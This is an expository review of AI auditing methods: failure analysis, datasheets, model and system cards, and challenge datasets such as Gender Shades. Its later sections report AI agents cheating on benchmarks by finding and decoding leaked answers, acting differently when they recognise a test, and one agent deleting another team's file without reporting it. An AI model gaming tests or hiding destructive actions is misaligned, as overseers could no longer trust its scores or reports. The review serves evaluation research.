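In 2020, Raji and colleagues knew of no FMEA that had examined ethical risks in a large-scale AI product. One of the most detailed applications of their procedure since then is *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (2022), in which Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues examined a model that some of them had built to find hip fractures in X-rays. They tested it on 400 images, half of which showed fractures. The model made ten errors and caught 95.5 percent of the fractures, compared with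 94.5 percent for the best radiologist in the comparison.

The team compared results by age, sex and type of fracture, as it had planned in advance, and found nothing alarming. A radiologist then looked at every error and noticed that several involved abnormal bones. When the team went back and labelled all such cases, it found six. The model had got three of them wrong, an error rate of 50 percent, compared with 2.5 percent overall. The team acknowledges that six cases are too few for a reliable rate, but they made up 1.5 percent of the images and accounted for three of the ten errors. The model had also missed a badly displaced fracture that a person would easily see.

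In a separate evaluation, the team tested the model on 81 X-rays from Stanford. At the cutoff chosen in Adelaide, where the team had trained the model, it caught only 75 percent of fractures, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues considered clinically unusable. A much lower cutoff raised this to 97.4 percent, but the share of healthy hips that the model correctly cleared fell from 100 to 87.8 percent. A hospital would have to find its own cutoff before using the model. The team had no data on patients' race or ethnicity, so it could not check whether the model performed differently across these groups. It planned a clinical trial as the next step.

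*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) describes the version of SMACTR that this work is based on. It divides the tasks between developers, who can retrain the model, and users such as hospitals, who can't retrain it but can restrict its use. For example, if further monitoring confirmed the problem with deformed bones, a hospital could send those patients' X-rays to a human reader.

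The hip audit's FMEA rated only severity and occurrence, each from 1 to 4. The team omitted detection because hospital staff could not easily notice most of the failures, so nearly all would have received the same rating. Liu and colleagues warn against treating the product of the two ratings as a measure of safety or using it to set a threshold for acceptable risk. They recommend it only for ranking the failures, but it can distort the ranking too. A catastrophic failure that happens at most once in six months scores 4 (4 × 1), the same as a failure rated 2 on both scales.

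Rismani and colleagues tried FMEA on text-to-image models. They held workshops with 15 artists, interviewed eight people who had developed or evaluated such models, and analysed several stages of development and use. They identified 22 ways that cleaning the training data could fail, 12 of which had clear social or ethical consequences. In one failure that had received little attention, a filter meant to remove non-English text could also remove new English words. Since such words often come from marginalised groups, the finished model might serve artists from those groups badly.

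They then repeated the exercise with system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), which examines who controls what in a system and what happens if an instruction is missing, wrong or late. This showed that the team responsible for ethics might send its filtering requirements to the product team too late for anyone to use them, a problem the FMEA had not uncovered. Auditors who look only at the parts of a model would probably miss it.

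Each analysis of one stage took the lead researcher 10 to 12 hours, which is little time by the standards of AI development. But the researchers relied on interviews and public documents, and described the results as illustrative. They identified plausible failures, but nobody has checked how many of them occur in a particular product.

### Systems built from several components

A photo booth also has a camera, a screen and a place to store pictures. Its detector could pass every test and still fail after the client installs a new camera that sends images in a different format. The same problem arises on a larger scale when a company builds a product around another company's general-purpose model.

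*A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) reviews audits of the connections where things can go wrong. It distinguishes three kinds: between the components of one system, between a system and its surroundings, and between two or more AI systems. For example, a hospital's software might corrupt patient records before they reach a diagnostic model, doctors might misuse the model's advice, or a language model's summary of a patient's notes might cause a second model to predict the patient's risk wrongly.

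The reviewers found that only 58 of 4,259 documents met their criteria. Of these, 65.5 percent proposed an audit method instead of applying an existing one, and fewer than 5 percent referred to an established standard or certification. The documents covered 33 qualities, from robustness to trust. Some measured a model's accuracy and reported it as the whole system's performance. The review came out in August 2026, but its literature search ended in November 2024, so it leaves out nearly two years of work on AI agents and other multi-part systems.

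Nearly three-quarters of the audits were internal. Davis and colleagues suggest that this may be because insiders have the necessary access, but that access often doesn't extend beyond the company. When AstraZeneca's AI development was audited, outside partners had supplied training data and models, which limited what the drug company and its auditors could examine. Only about a quarter of the 58 documents explicitly discussed involving vendors. Company X would have the same difficulty if it bought its smile detector from a supplier that refused to disclose the training data.

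### Whether two teams would find the same problems

Nobody appears to have published a test in which separate teams apply SMACTR to the same AI system and compare their findings. A similar test of FMEA in an English hospital trust had discouraging results. Two teams each analysed how staff prescribe, give and monitor two antibiotics. Each team listed 50 possible failures, but only 17 appeared on both lists. The teams' scores also differed markedly, so they set different priorities.

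Shebl and colleagues compared the two teams' work with the trust's incident reports. Of 22 relevant incidents, seven involved missed doses, the most common type of failure, which neither team had listed. The teams also rated failures as more severe and more frequent than the staff who had reported similar incidents did. Staff don't report every incident, so the teams may have been closer to the truth about frequency, but that would not excuse leaving out missed doses.

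Individuals within one team can disagree just as much. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, staff at a British radiotherapy centre separately rated 34 possible failures in lung treatment. For half of them, the ratings of severity, occurrence or detection differed by more than five points on the ten-point scale. The staff then met and agreed on final scores. Those scores alone don't show how far apart the raters had been, so an audit file should keep the individual ratings as well.

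These were hospital procedures that people had carried out many times. AI audit teams often face a new product whose failures nobody has seen yet, so there is little reason to expect them to agree more closely. A company could check this fairly cheaply by having two teams audit the same product.

### Missing records, unaudited products and borrowed criteria

When documents are missing, SMACTR allows auditors to write them themselves or have the product team reconstruct them. Auditors who write them may end up judging the development process by their own account of it and, even with good intentions, may make a haphazard process look orderly. The design history file should therefore show who wrote each document and when, and keep reconstructed records separate from those made at the time.

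The procedure also starts only after somebody has decided that a product needs an audit. Raji and colleagues say that choosing what to audit is equally important, but leave it outside their framework. *Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis* describes a hospital trial of FMEA. Over six months, staff proposed 19 topics and completed eight assessments. Seven others did not go ahead because participants lacked time, and three because the person responsible considered the assessment unnecessary. In the remaining case, a unit was interested but could not identify a suitable process. The person in charge of the unit or process always decided whether to do the assessment. If an AI company worked the same way, the manager who wanted to ship a product could decide that it did not need an audit.

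Finally, Company X's auditors can judge the booth only against the company's own broad principles. The hip-fracture team had a firmer standard because it could compare its model with radiologists doing the same job. It could also call a model that missed a quarter of fractures unusable without relying on corporate principles.

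## Documentation exercises and what they record

Most records in an AI audit come from the team that built the product. Companies collect them through documentation exercises, which are structured sets of questions that a team must answer in writing about its data, model or finished service. Researchers at Google, Microsoft, IBM and several universities proposed the best-known exercises in 2018. Developers of frontier models now also publish much longer reports called system cards.

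### Datasheets and FactSheets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed that datasets used to train and test AI come with datasheets like those for capacitors and other electronic components, which list operating characteristics, test results and recommended uses. Its template has about fifty questions in seven groups, which cover the dataset's purpose and funding, contents, collection, cleaning and labelling, suitable uses, distribution, and maintenance.

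Each group of questions is meant to prevent a particular kind of misuse. For photographs of people, the questions on content cover which subgroups appear and in what proportions. The photo booth's auditors would learn from the answers that older faces are scarce. The questions on collection cover whether the people consented to the use of their pictures and whether they can later withdraw consent.

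Gebru and colleagues tried the questions on product teams at two large technology companies. An early version had a separate section on legal and ethical considerations, which the teams tended to avoid, so the researchers spread those questions through the other sections. On lawyers' advice, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the underlying facts instead. An engineer can usually say whether anyone notified the people in a dataset's photographs, but may not know whether the law required it.

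IBM's version, *FactSheets* (Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues, 2018), covers a complete AI service, because a service may combine several models, and components that are safe separately can be unsafe together. It is based on the supplier's declaration of conformity, a document in which a manufacturer states, with evidence, that its own product meets a standard. The questions cover the service's purpose, how the supplier tested it, the results, known biases, resistance to attack, and performance on data unlike the training data.

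A supplier could add test results to a FactSheet but never remove them, and would have to issue a new version whenever it changed the service. The ban on removing results would stop a company from quietly deleting a bad one, but the company could still choose not to include it.

### One model card, field by field

A model card is one or two pages long. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed nine fields and filled them in for a smile detector trained on CelebA, as the photo booth's detector was. The table shows what Company X's auditors could learn from that card if the booth used the same detector.

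| Field | Entry on the card | What it tells the booth's auditors |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Version 1, from 2018, by researchers at Google and the University of Toronto; a neural network for images | Which version they need to test |
| Intended use | Adding cartoon smiles, describing pictures to blind people, finding smiling photographs; mainly for younger audiences; not for judging emotion | A booth for pensioners is a doubtful use |
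| Factors | Gender, age, race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity may all matter; the results cover only gender and age | Six factors remain untested |
| Metrics | Four error rates, with margins of error, at a stated cutoff | How to recalculate the results |
| Evaluation data | CelebA's test photographs, as a basic proof of concept | The results do not come from booth photographs |
| Training data | CelebA's training photographs | Where to look for under-represented groups |
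| Quantitative analyses | Error rates by age and gender, separately and combined | Which customers the detector may fail |
| Ethical considerations | The faces belong to public figures, and the labels add no new information about them | Nothing about storing customers' faces |
| Caveats and recommendations | No labels for race or skin type; gender only as male or female | Which tests to add |

The false discovery rate, the share of the detector's "smile" labels that are wrong, was much higher for older men than for other groups, but it depends partly on how often people in each group smile. Suppose the detector finds 90 percent of smiles in every group and wrongly flags 5 percent of unsmiling faces. If 600 people in a group of 1,000 are smiling, it labels 540 of them correctly and flags 20 others by mistake, so 3.6 percent of its "smile" labels are wrong. If only 200 are smiling, it labels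 180 correctly and flags 40 by mistake, so 18 percent are wrong.

The detector is equally accurate for both groups by the usual measures, but its false discovery rate is five times higher for older men. An auditor would need to know how many of the older men were smiling to tell whether the detector really works worse for them.

A vague entry gives an auditor nothing to check. Suppose Company X writes, "The model performs well for customers of all ages." Nobody could show this is wrong, because the company has not defined "well" or listed the ages it tested. An auditable entry might read: "In March we tested version 1.2, at a cutoff of 0.5, on 2,000 photographs of smiling booth customers. It missed 60 of 1,000 smiles among customers over 65 and 30 of 1,000 among younger customers. The photographs and test script are in the audit file." This entry could also be false, but an auditor could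 check it by rerunning the test. *EvalCards* (2025) makes a similar point about general-purpose models, whose developers can advertise "multilingual support" without saying which languages they tested.

A completed document proves that someone answered the question, but the answer may still be false. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are "not intended to serve as verification or proof of a dataset's composition". Mitchell and colleagues concede that a model card's accuracy depends on the integrity of the people who write it. The booth's datasheet had every expected field, yet its skin-tone figures were reversed. A written answer is still useful because an auditor can compare it with the data and, if it is signed and dated, ask its author to explain it.

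### Making the team think and informing outsiders

Gebru and colleagues wanted dataset creators to reflect on their datasets and users to get the information they need. To encourage reflection, they advise teams to read every question before collecting any data, when they can still change their plans. A team that first reads the question about consent after downloading a million photographs can do little to change its answer.

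These aims can conflict. An honest engineer might write, "We don't know whether these people agreed, and some of them are probably children." Auditors need to read that, but a company lawyer would want to remove it before publication. Gebru and colleagues acknowledge that a datasheet may expose a company to legal risk or reveal proprietary information. A company could keep a frank version for its auditors and publish a shorter one, but outsiders would then have to trust its choice of what to leave out.

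Boyd (2020), in *Understanding and Intervening in Machine Learning Ethics*, tested whether datasheets help the engineers who read them. She asked 23 engineers to plan a system for a fictional jewellery chain that wanted its cameras to recognise repeat thieves and spot suspicious behaviour. They all received 171 photographs, of which 71 percent appeared to show men and 89 percent white people. Boyd randomly chose 11 engineers to receive a datasheet as well. All 23 talked through their work for about 25 minutes. In the interview that followed, she did not ask about ethics until the end.

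Seven of the 11 engineers with a datasheet raised an ethical problem unprompted, compared with four of the 12 without one. The result is encouraging but weak, since chance alone would produce a gap at least this large more than one time in five. Only four of the seven were reading the datasheet when they first raised a problem. The datasheet was also unusually candid, because Boyd had stated in it that the source of the photographs was heavily male and white.

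One engineer joked through several questions about the people in the photographs, then read that nobody had analysed how the dataset might affect those people and said, "Alright, now I'm starting to feel uncomfortable." But noticing a problem does not guarantee a good solution, and an engineer in the other group planned to correct the racial imbalance by digitally darkening the faces of light-skinned people.

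The people who write datasheets may get less out of them. For *Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (2022), Heger, Marquis and colleagues asked 14 practitioners at one large technology company to answer the datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently used. Several found the exercise thought-provoking, but the practitioners generally did not connect the questions with possible harm to people until the interviewers prompted them. They cared more about whether they had permission to use a dataset than about whether they should use it.

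The reasons for skipping documentation were mostly practical. "My job is to ship stuff. Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one data scientist said. Others regarded the code as the only reliable record, because written descriptions go out of date. Some noted that colleagues ask questions in meetings instead of reading the documentation. One team had begun writing its own short datasheets after finding that it could not use some valuable data because nobody had recorded where the data came from. Engineers may document more willingly when missing records disrupt their own work.

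### What developers leave out

Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, encourages them to document each model with a model card. In October 2022 it hosted 74,970 models, of which 32,111 (42.8 percent) had one. According to *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024), the models with cards accounted for 90.5 percent of downloads. The cards were often short, averaging 191 words.

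| Section | All cards that include it | 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers usually described how they had trained a model but seldom how well it worked or where it failed. Even among the most popular models, fewer than half of the cards had an evaluation section. Liang and colleagues identified sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed some with unusual headings. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) found 97 different headings for usage information alone in a later sample of 100 cards. More than 90 percent of those cards included evaluation metrics, far more than in the earlier study, but the two studies chose and classified their cards differently, so the gap is not good evidence that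 documentation improved. About 65 percent of the later cards mentioned safety testing, often only superficially.

Liang and colleagues also tested whether better cards attract more users. A Hugging Face employee wrote detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation, spending about 40 minutes on each. The researchers compared these models' downloads in the three weeks before and after the cards were added with those of 92 similar models. Average weekly downloads rose by 29 percent in one batch of 16 models (95 percent confidence interval about 11 to 47 percent) and by 2.2 percent in the other batch of 26, no more than for the comparison models.

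The researchers suggest that the Thanksgiving holiday may have hidden an effect in the larger batch. This is unconvincing because the holiday fell within three weeks of both uploads. If the increase is real, it gives companies a commercial reason to write fuller cards, but it would not show that anyone used the models more safely.

### System cards for frontier models

System cards are much longer than the one or two pages Mitchell and colleagues had in mind, and they concentrate on dangerous capabilities and on the safeguards around a model. There is no common format. Mamirov and colleagues compared the documents for five models from late 2025 or earlier:

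- OpenAI's GPT-5 had the most extensive safety section, with tests for biological and cyber risks, deception and flattery, and attacks by outside testers.
- Anthropic's Claude 4.5 had the most detail on how the model behaves when it acts on its own, including whether it games its training rewards.
- Google's Gemini 3 covered training data, architecture and energy use as well as safety.
- xAI's Grok 4.1 concentrated on which requests the model refuses and how easily users can get round those refusals.
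- Meta's Llama 4 gave more space to environmental impact and to adapting the model.

This variety makes it hard for a reader to tell whether a company found no problem or did not look. Mamirov and colleagues also had three language models grade the public documentation of 50 models, for less than $3 in total. The documentation lost the most points on tests of deception, made-up facts and child safety. xAI scored about 80 percent, near the top. In the same year, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), which used different questions and human reviewers, gave it 14 out of 100. A completeness score depends heavily on who writes the questions and who grades the answers.

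Some model cards are published late or not at all. Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its card about three weeks later. That April, OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI launched Grok 4 in July 2025 and published a card in August. A late card can still help outside researchers, but it cannot help customers decide whether to use the model on the day of release. Developers also assign labels such as "experimental" and "frontier" themselves, and these labels can affect when or whether a card is published. Companies sometimes stop disclosing information they used to publish. In 2024, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy used in training, but in 2025 it did not, according to Wan and colleagues.

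Outsiders often cannot repeat the tests that a card describes. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) gathered 213 published results for GPT-5 and found that 202 lacked at least one of two basic settings: the temperature, which controls how random the answers are, and the maximum answer length. OpenAI was not solely responsible, since other organisations reported 186 of the results. These omissions make it hard to explain why published scores differ. On one mathematics test, scores for GPT-5 ranged from 84.7 to 98.9 percent.

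Even with the right settings, a model may score high only because its training data included the answers. None of the 13 companies that Wan and colleagues assessed adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Publishing more documents does not necessarily let outsiders check a developer's safety claims. For Claude Mythos Preview, released to selected organisations in April 2026, Anthropic published a technical report and a risk assessment, and Britain's AI Security Institute published its own evaluation. Yet key sections of the risk assessment are redacted, and outsiders cannot reproduce the main safety results, as *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026) points out. Some secrecy is reasonable, because full details of a hacking or biological-weapons test could help an attacker. But developers can often do more to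 make their results reproducible. In one evaluation, Anthropic replaced the constantly changing live web with a fixed set of about 100,000 documents so that the test could be repeated under the same conditions.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) offers a checklist for reporting tests of chemical and biological risks, developed with comments from 23 outside experts. A reviewer gives a report one point for each criterion it meets, half a point for each it partly meets, and none for the rest. This would expose missing details, but a poor test could still score full marks if the developer described it completely.

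### Keeping documentation from becoming box-ticking

Critics have long worried that teams will treat these documents as a formality. *Ethics Sheets for AI Tasks* (2021) praises datasheets and model cards but warns that people tend to fill them with boilerplate. A common remedy is to ask open questions instead of yes/no ones, as Raji and colleagues advise for design checklists. Gebru and colleagues worded their datasheet questions this way, but practitioners in Heger and colleagues' study still missed the ethical point when answering them. The study suggests that open wording is not enough by itself, though it was not a fair trial of datasheets, because participants received all the questions in a single document without the advice on when to answer each one.

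Open answers are also hard to compare. *TEDI* (2025) instead uses 143 narrow questions whose answers a reader can verify in a dataset's documentation. This made it possible to compare more than 100 datasets, many of which fell short of minimum ethical standards. A company could use open questions while the team is making decisions and narrow ones when auditors check the result.

Automation could remove much of the tedium. Arnold and colleagues expected software to fill in most of a FactSheet while engineers built the service. Software records which version of a model ran on which data better than a tired engineer does, and it keeps the record current. But it can also fill a page without anyone thinking. On Hugging Face, 542 of the 639 environmental-impact sections came from automatic tools and matched the tools' standard text. The practitioners Heger and colleagues interviewed wanted as much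 automation as possible, while Gebru and colleagues oppose automating datasheets because it would defeat their purpose of prompting reflection.

Language models make this disagreement more pressing because they can draft the explanations as well as the numbers. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) uses a template with questions about which factors affect a model's performance, which of them the developers tested, and why they chose those. A language model can copy the tested factors from a results file, but if nobody wrote down the reasons, it can only guess, and a fluent guess is harder to spot than a blank. Automatic grading may also miss the guess, since Mamirov and colleagues' graders looked for specific, substantial text and did not check whether it was true. It would be safer to let software fill in facts that it can link to a file, and to leave the reasons blank until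 a named person supplies them.

The remaining remedy is to give someone the power to reject a poor document. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that companies keep any training dataset that lacks a datasheet out of their registry. This rule would stop people from skipping the datasheet, but an engineer in a hurry could still satisfy it with a page of boilerplate. A reviewer would have to read the answers, send back the vague ones and recalculate a few of the figures, much as a bank's model reviewers are supposed to do. None of the studies of datasheets and model cards described here tested giving a reviewer the power to reject a document.

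## Challenge datasets: testing for the failures a developer fears

Checking the figures on a model card will not reveal a failure that nobody tested for. Auditors look for such failures with challenge datasets, which are test sets built to expose a particular feared failure. An ordinary benchmark measures average performance, usually on cases that its makers could gather in bulk. For years the standard benchmark for face recognition was Labeled Faces in the Wild, a collection of celebrity photographs. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) cites an estimate that 77.5 percent of the faces in this collection were male and 83.5 percent were white. A system that scored 97.35 percent on it could still have failed often on Black women, because there were too few to affect the score much.

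### Building the dataset

Suppose Company X's failure analysis suggests that the photo booth may miss the smiles of older customers in dim light. The auditors measure whether the detector misses more smiles among customers over 65 than among younger ones, and whether dim light widens the gap. To do this, they compare four groups, made up of the two age groups in two kinds of light. They also have to decide who labels each customer's age and expression, since a wrong label will look like a detector error.

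Auditors then collect about the same number of smiles for each group, even if few pensioners use the booth in the dark. A random sample of 1,000 customers might include only 20 people from that group, too few for a useful measurement. The overall score on a balanced set doesn't reflect ordinary use of the booth, so auditors who want a score that does have to weight each group's error rate by its share of real customers.

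To test the effect of lighting, the auditors could instead photograph each customer twice, once in bright light and once in dim light. If the detector catches many smiles in the bright photographs that it misses in the dim ones, the light is the likely cause, because nothing else changed. In 2018, researchers at Johns Hopkins University applied the same idea to language with the Winogender schemas, 720 sentences that test whether software links a pronoun to the right person. Matching sentences differ only in the pronoun. When "he" replaced "she", a rule-based program changed its answer in 68 percent of pairs and a neural network in 13 percent.

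This method doesn't suit every failure a developer fears. If the auditors used software to age a young customer's face, the detector might make errors because the wrinkles were artificial, which would make the test a poor measure of how it performs on real pensioners.

Before running the test, the auditors write down the measure, the cutoff and how they will score awkward cases, such as when the camera fails to find a face. The customer would count that as a missed smile, but auditors who decide after seeing the results can pick the rule that makes the detector look best. After the test, the auditors report each group's error rate separately, with the number of cases it is based on.

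### Gender Shades and the re-test

Buolamwini and Gebru examined whether commercial software that labels faces as male or female worked equally well for all skin types. Existing test sets were of little use for this. One, IJB-A, came from the US standards agency NIST and was meant to be geographically diverse, but 79.6 percent of the people in it had lighter skin and only 4.4 percent were darker-skinned women.

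The researchers therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. They chose these countries because their parliaments had many women and most of their people had skin tones toward one end of the range or the other. A dermatologist settled each person's skin type on a six-point scale, which the researchers split into lighter and darker halves. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3 percent of the dataset.

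In spring 2017 Buolamwini and Gebru ran the portraits through products from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++. The products classified 87.9 to 93.7 percent of faces correctly overall, which a company might have thought good enough for release. They misclassified at most 0.8 percent of lighter-skinned men, but 20.8 to 34.7 percent of darker-skinned women. Microsoft's product made about 80 errors, about 56 of them on darker-skinned women.

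The mix of faces in a test set has a large effect on the average error rate. IBM's product got 12.1 percent of the parliamentarians wrong. It would have got about 5 percent wrong if the error rate in each group had been the same but the mix of people had matched IJB-A's.

The African portraits were generally of lower quality than the European ones, which could have explained the gap. To check this, Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the 437 South Africans, whose portraits were consistent and who included people with lighter and darker skin. Microsoft's product misclassified 23.8 percent of the darker-skinned women and nobody else in this group.

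The three companies received the results in December 2017, about two months before the public did. IBM released a new version 66 days later, and Microsoft and Face++ took about six months. In August 2018 Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and added two companies that the first study had not named, Amazon and Kairos. The table gives the share of faces that each product misclassified.

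| Company | All faces, 2017 | Darker-skinned women, 2017 | All faces, 2018 | Darker-skinned women, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 1.6% | 4.1% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 4.4% | 17.0% |
| Kairos | not tested | not tested | 6.6% | 22.5% |
| Amazon | not tested | not tested | 8.7% | 31.4% |

The three named companies improved most for darker-skinned women, and their overall accuracy also rose. Amazon and Kairos were about as inaccurate in 2018 as the named companies had been a year earlier. Nobody had tested those two in 2017, so they may have been improving too.

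The re-test left out any face that a product failed to detect. If a product overlooked darker faces more often than lighter ones, its published error rates would understate the problem.

### Face analysis in government tests

The US government had done some similar testing before. In 2015 NIST compared nine programs that classify gender and found that they were 1.8 to 12.5 percent less accurate on women's faces than on men's. It also looked at ethnicity, using country of origin as a proxy, but none of its ten locations was in Africa or the Caribbean, so it could not have found the gap that *Gender Shades* reported. NIST did not consider demographic groups in its separate tests of face recognition, which matches a face to an identity, until 2019.

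When NIST did compare groups that year, across 189 algorithms, African American women often had the highest rate of false matches.

In 2024 NIST, a US government agency, reported on six programs that estimate a person's age. Their average error on visa photographs had fallen from 4.3 years in 2014 to 3.1 years, but the errors were still almost always larger for women than for men.

In December 2025 Britain's Home Office published tests of the software that police used to search a national image database. At one setting, the software returned false matches for 0.04 percent of white people, 4 percent of Asian people and 5.5 percent of Black people who were not in the database. The 5.5 percent average understates the failure for Black women, whose rate was 9.9 percent, compared with 0.4 percent for Black men. The government said it had bought a replacement in which testers had found no statistically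 significant bias.

### How many cases are enough

"No statistically significant bias" means little without the number of cases, because a small test can miss a large gap. The arithmetic is easiest for a test with no failures. If a system fails on a share p of cases, the chance that it passes n independent trials in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this chance to 5 percent and solving for p gives the "rule of three", an upper bound on the failure rate of about 3/n with 95 percent confidence.

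Three hundred test runs without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 1 percent. If a million people each used the system once, nearly 10,000 of them could experience the failure.

In *Gender Shades*, Face++ made no errors on the South African portraits of lighter-skinned women, but there were only about 27 of them, so its true error rate for this group could have been 10 percent. On the full set of portraits, its error rate for lighter-skinned women was 6 percent.

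The trials also have to be independent. A developer who runs 30 prompts ten times each has 300 results, but may learn little about how the model handles other prompts.

Comparing two groups takes many more cases. Suppose the smile detector really misses 5 percent of younger customers' smiles and 8 percent of older customers'. The auditors want an 80 percent chance of detecting this difference, which statisticians call the power of the test. They also want no more than a 5 percent chance of reporting a difference if there is none, which is the significance level. The usual formula for the number of cases in each group is:

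n ≈ 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 7.85 comes from the chosen power and significance level. With error rates of 5 and 8 percent, the formula gives roughly 1,050 smiles per group. The auditors would need about 3,800 per group to tell 5 percent from 6.5 percent, because the formula divides by the square of the gap.

Buolamwini and Gebru's dataset included about 270 darker-skinned women. With groups of that size, a test can reliably distinguish a 5 percent error rate only from rates of about 12 percent or more. That sample was large enough to detect the gaps they found, which were between 20 and 35 percentage points. It is less useful for judging the improved products, since Microsoft's remaining 1.5 percent error rate represents about four women.

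Testing many groups also raises the risk of false alarms. If auditors make 20 independent comparisons at the 5 percent significance level and no real differences exist, they have a 64 percent chance of at least one false alarm. This is another reason to name the groups beforehand.

Developers can benefit from chance in a similar way. Suppose a company tests ten equally good variants of a model and reports only the best score. If the scores vary independently, the best will be too high by about 1.5 standard errors on average, where the standard error is the typical size of the chance variation in a score. On a test of 1,000 questions with a true score of 80 percent, the standard error is about 1.3 points, so the reported score will be about two points too high on average. The company could remove this error by retesting the chosen variant on new questions and reporting that score.

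### How self-run tests mislead

Singh, Nan and colleagues found this kind of selection on Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote for the better of two anonymous models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that a few large developers could test many private variants and publish only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4 in April 2025. To see how much chance mattered, the researchers entered two identical copies of one model, and their scores differed by 17 points. The site's operators disputed parts of the analysis and replied that any developer could submit more models. That answers the complaint about unequal treatment, but the best of 27 scores is still not a fair estimate of a model's performance.

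A developer can also be selective within a single test. IBM reproduced the *Gender Shades* test after improving its product and reported an error rate of 3.46 percent for darker-skinned women, but *Actionable Auditing* measured 16.97 percent. IBM had counted only answers its software gave with more than 99 percent confidence, which presumably removed many of the hardest faces.

Leaked answers inflate scores too. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified, a popular set of programming problems. It had audited a sample of the problems and found flawed tests in more than half of them, as well as signs that leading models had seen some of the solutions.

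AI agents can also find the answers during the test. NIST calls this "solution contamination", which it defines as solving a task with information that the test's designers did not intend the agent to have and that it would lack in the real setting. According to MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), Anthropic found in March 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes worked out which benchmark it was taking, then found the answers online and decoded them.

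Such cheating can account for a large part of a score. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models 23 hacking tasks from the Cybench benchmark and checked all 1,518 runs. With no instruction against cheating, the models passed 41.5 percent of the tasks on average, but only 26.1 percent without cheating. Explicitly prohibiting cheating and threatening automatic failure reduced the rate of cheating from 33 to 8.5 percent. NIST had earlier found cheating in only 0.3 percent of Cybench logs, though it examined old records with a tool that could miss cases. According to Kouremetis, Anthropic had reported a pass rate of nearly 100 percent on Cybench for Claude Opus 4.6 without auditing the runs for cheating.

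Once a company knows the test, it can tune its product to pass. Raji and Buolamwini kept the parliamentary photo set private until after the re-test, but the original study described it well enough for anyone to rebuild it from public websites. *Saving Face* (2020) is therefore a useful check, because it used photographs of celebrities instead. The companies that had faced an earlier audit still had smaller gaps in gender classification, so their improvement was not limited to the parliamentary photographs. But Amazon and Microsoft had much larger gaps on other face-analysis tasks, which the earlier audits had not covered.

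A developer wants a low score on a test for dangerous capabilities, and can get one by testing the model poorly. It might give the model too little time, withhold useful tools, or test a version that refuses harmful requests even though an attacker could remove the refusals. OpenAI was more thorough with its gpt-oss models before it released their weights in August 2025 for anyone to download and modify. It trained a version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and tested that version. Recent models may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

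Clearview AI, which sells face recognition to the police, illustrates the worry that fairness tests draw attention away from other problems. The company claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" by a method it attributed to the American Civil Liberties Union. Raji, Xu and colleagues point out that this claim did not address the legal challenges over how the company had obtained its photographs. Some products may be objectionable even when they work. *Saving Face* argues that gender classification excludes transgender and non-binary people and can reinforce stereotypes, whether or not the label is correct.

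### Private test sets and outside testers

Frontier developers keep some of their test sets private, which makes leaks less likely. When OpenAI tested GPT-5 in 2025, it used 52 unpublished laboratory procedures written by specialists, with three troubleshooting questions about each. Its rough threshold was 36.4 percent, the score of an expert at the 80th percentile of a group of 12. With 156 questions, a score near that level has a margin of error of about 7.5 points either way, so a model that scored 40 percent might be no better than the expert.

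Another of OpenAI's private sets had 20 items, drawn from research and engineering problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day. With so few items, a model that failed all 20 in one attempt each might still be able to solve about 14 percent of such problems. Good private questions are scarce because experts have to write them or a company has to encounter suitable problems in its own work.

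Developers also use private questions written by outsiders. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 on virology tasks developed with SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science.

Readers of a system card cannot inspect private questions or count the runs that a company left out. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announces a partial remedy, in which the company has begun to give a team from METR access similar to an employee's and METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. That access could let an outside team check whether the questions were sound and whether the reported score came from one of many runs.

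Outside testers keep private test sets too. The security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* on 1 December 2026. It publishes results for each model but withholds the test items to keep them out of training data. One of the tracker's 17 benchmarks measures how often AI agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes an example in which an agent that was supposed to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using, and finished without reporting it.

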